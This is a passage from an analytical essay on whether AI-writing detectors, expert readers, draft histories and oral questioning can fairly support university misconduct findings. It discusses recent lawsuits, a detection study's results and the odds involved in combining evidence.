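At least two American cases were still open in the summer of 2026. In one, Thierry Rignol is suing Yale over his suspension from its executive MBA programme. A teaching assistant flagged his exam, one of 72, partly because it was unusually long, and a professor then ran it through GPTZero, according to eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026). Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* reports that the judge has refused to suspend the penalty while the case continues. Yale also found that Rignol had not been forthcoming during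 its investigation, according to the ruling quoted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*, so he would still have to deal with that finding even if he showed that GPTZero was wrong.

The other case involves a University of Michigan student with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, who received disciplinary probation and had to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She argues that people could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for AI. In July 2026 the judge refused to let her sue anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). An innocent student may therefore have to attach their name to the accusation permanently to challenge it in court.

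A successful internal appeal avoids that cost. Wallace (2026) reported in October, in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, that a University of Houston-Downtown student won an appeal of an F for suspected AI use.

Marber required Adelphi to consider the evidence Newby supplied. When the second-language student complained about Turnitin, the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales expected the university to question its own evidence as well. That seems the better standard, since few students can find out how often a detector is wrong about people like them.

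### Drafts and oral questioning

Unlike most cases, Newby's had a possible witness, the tutor who had helped with the essay. Marber mentions no statement from the tutor. Students who work alone usually have only their drafts and their word processor's version history as evidence.

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents can now write and revise a document in stages, leaving a history that looks human. It also argues that a university can't fairly penalise students for lacking drafts unless the assignment told them in advance to keep them. Constant recording may also do harm if students who fear an accusation stop experimenting and write in whatever style seems safest.

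Drafts are more useful for clearing a student than for convicting one. An honest writer is much more likely than a cheating one to have a draft history that shows abandoned arguments and changes made after a tutor's comments. But a missing history is weak evidence of cheating, because many honest students write an essay in one sitting or paste it in from another program.

Oral questioning instead tests whether the student understands the work. Bassett and colleagues say a lecturer may ask any student to discuss an essay as part of the assessment, and may fail one who refuses, because the student has not shown the required learning. But once a misconduct investigation begins, they say, the student has a right to silence, and using it should not count against them. They weaken this position by adding that a refusal or inability to discuss the work is strong evidence that a university might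 use in an investigation.

The distinction is still useful, because it lets a university act on a lack of understanding without proving that AI wrote anything. But the questions have to be about the essay, and Marber's account of the meeting with Newby records a question about Grammarly and none about world history. An autistic student may also do badly in an unexpected interview for reasons unrelated to the essay, so sending the questions in writing beforehand and allowing an adviser in the room could make the answers better evidence.

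### What experienced readers can detect

Yang's hearing panel trusted the graders to recognise AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether people can do this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They first had five freelancers judge 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o under the same titles. The four freelancers who did not use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect.

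The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience. These five experts judged 300 articles in five batches, each with 30 human and 30 AI texts. For the last batch, the researchers had OpenAI's o1-Pro write articles that avoided the clues the experts said they looked for. Five detectors judged the same texts. The table shows how many of the 30 AI articles each caught in the three hardest batches:

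| | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanized | Human articles flagged, all batches, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 30 | 29 | 30 | 0 |
| Pangram | 30 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| GPTZero | 30 | 23 | 14 | 1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 17 | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| Binoculars | 18 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| RADAR | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last column adds up the published rates for each batch. For Fast-DetectGPT, the paper's overall rate of 7.2% is higher than the rates for its batches imply. A second Pangram model, built for humanized text, caught 29 of the humanized articles but also flagged three of the 30 human-written ones in that batch.

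These results also show that a single favourable detector verdict can be weak evidence. RADAR classed all 30 humanized articles as human, so anyone who submitted one could have shown a panel that result in their defence.

The experts were much less reliable individually. One caught none of the humanized articles, and another flagged seven of the 30 human articles in the same batch. A majority vote corrected these mistakes. On average, each expert wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human articles. If their errors were independent, at least three of the five would wrongly flag the same article only about 0.2% of the time. The experts looked for different things, such as invented names, unnatural quotations or the flow of an argument, so independent errors are more plausible for them than for detectors that all measure predictability.

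Even so, zero errors on 150 human articles is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2%. The articles were professionally edited journalism, not coursework, and the chatbots are now old. The experts were not teachers, and four confident freelancers did little better than chance, so a lecturer who feels sure may still be wrong. A university that wants to rely on readers could first test them on essays whose origin it knows. At the study's rate of $2 per reading, five opinions on a disputed essay would cost about $10.

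Readers can also point to the passages that made them suspicious, which gives the student something to answer. But they still point mostly to wording. When they wrongly called a text AI-written, almost a third of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the human author had used words such as "delve" or "crucial". Even a reader who correctly recognises AI wording can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the student's essay or only polished it.

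### Whether a score can ever count as evidence

Bassett and colleagues, seven staff members at Australian universities and a school, argue against any use of detectors in misconduct cases. They say that in real use nobody knows who wrote the flagged essay, so nobody can check whether the flag was right. A person could have written any text that a chatbot produces. The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how many students use AI, which no university knows.

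Bassett and colleagues consider the usual corroboration circular. Staff who see a flag look for stock phrases, find them and conclude that the detector was right, although they would have overlooked the same phrases in an essay that wasn't flagged. The paper compares using several detectors to consulting several phrenologists. It concludes that no combination of detector scores, stylistic clues, similarity to a chatbot's answer, changes in style, missing drafts, silence and confessions under pressure can ever show that misconduct is more likely than not. Fabricated references are different because submitting them is misconduct whether the student or a chatbot invented them.

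The best reply is that a panel can conclude that a flag is more likely right than wrong without knowing the exact share of AI papers. With the error rates in their own example, which Mount Royal University also used, the panel only needs good reason to think that the share is above about 1% and that few students reword their text. The possibility that a person wrote the essay shows only that the error rate is above zero. The comparison with phrenology also fails for the best detectors, which have done very well on texts of known origin.

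The claim that no combination can ever be enough is too strong as well. Suppose that a panel starts with a 10% chance that a student used AI, or odds of 1 to 9, and has three pieces of evidence, each three times as common among students who used AI as among those who didn't. If they are independent, the odds become

(3 × 3 × 3) ÷ 9 = 3

or 3 to 1, a 75% chance. But if all three are reactions to the same smooth wording, they count only once. The odds are then 3 to 9, and the chance is 25%.

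Bassett and colleagues are therefore wrong about what is possible but often right about what universities do. A second detector, a lecturer's suspicion and a list of stock phrases may add almost no evidence beyond the first detector's score.

The reply also depends on the detector's error rates holding for the student in question. Newby is autistic, had worked with a tutor and had apparently run his essay through Grammarly. There seems to be no published false positive rate for Turnitin on essays like his.
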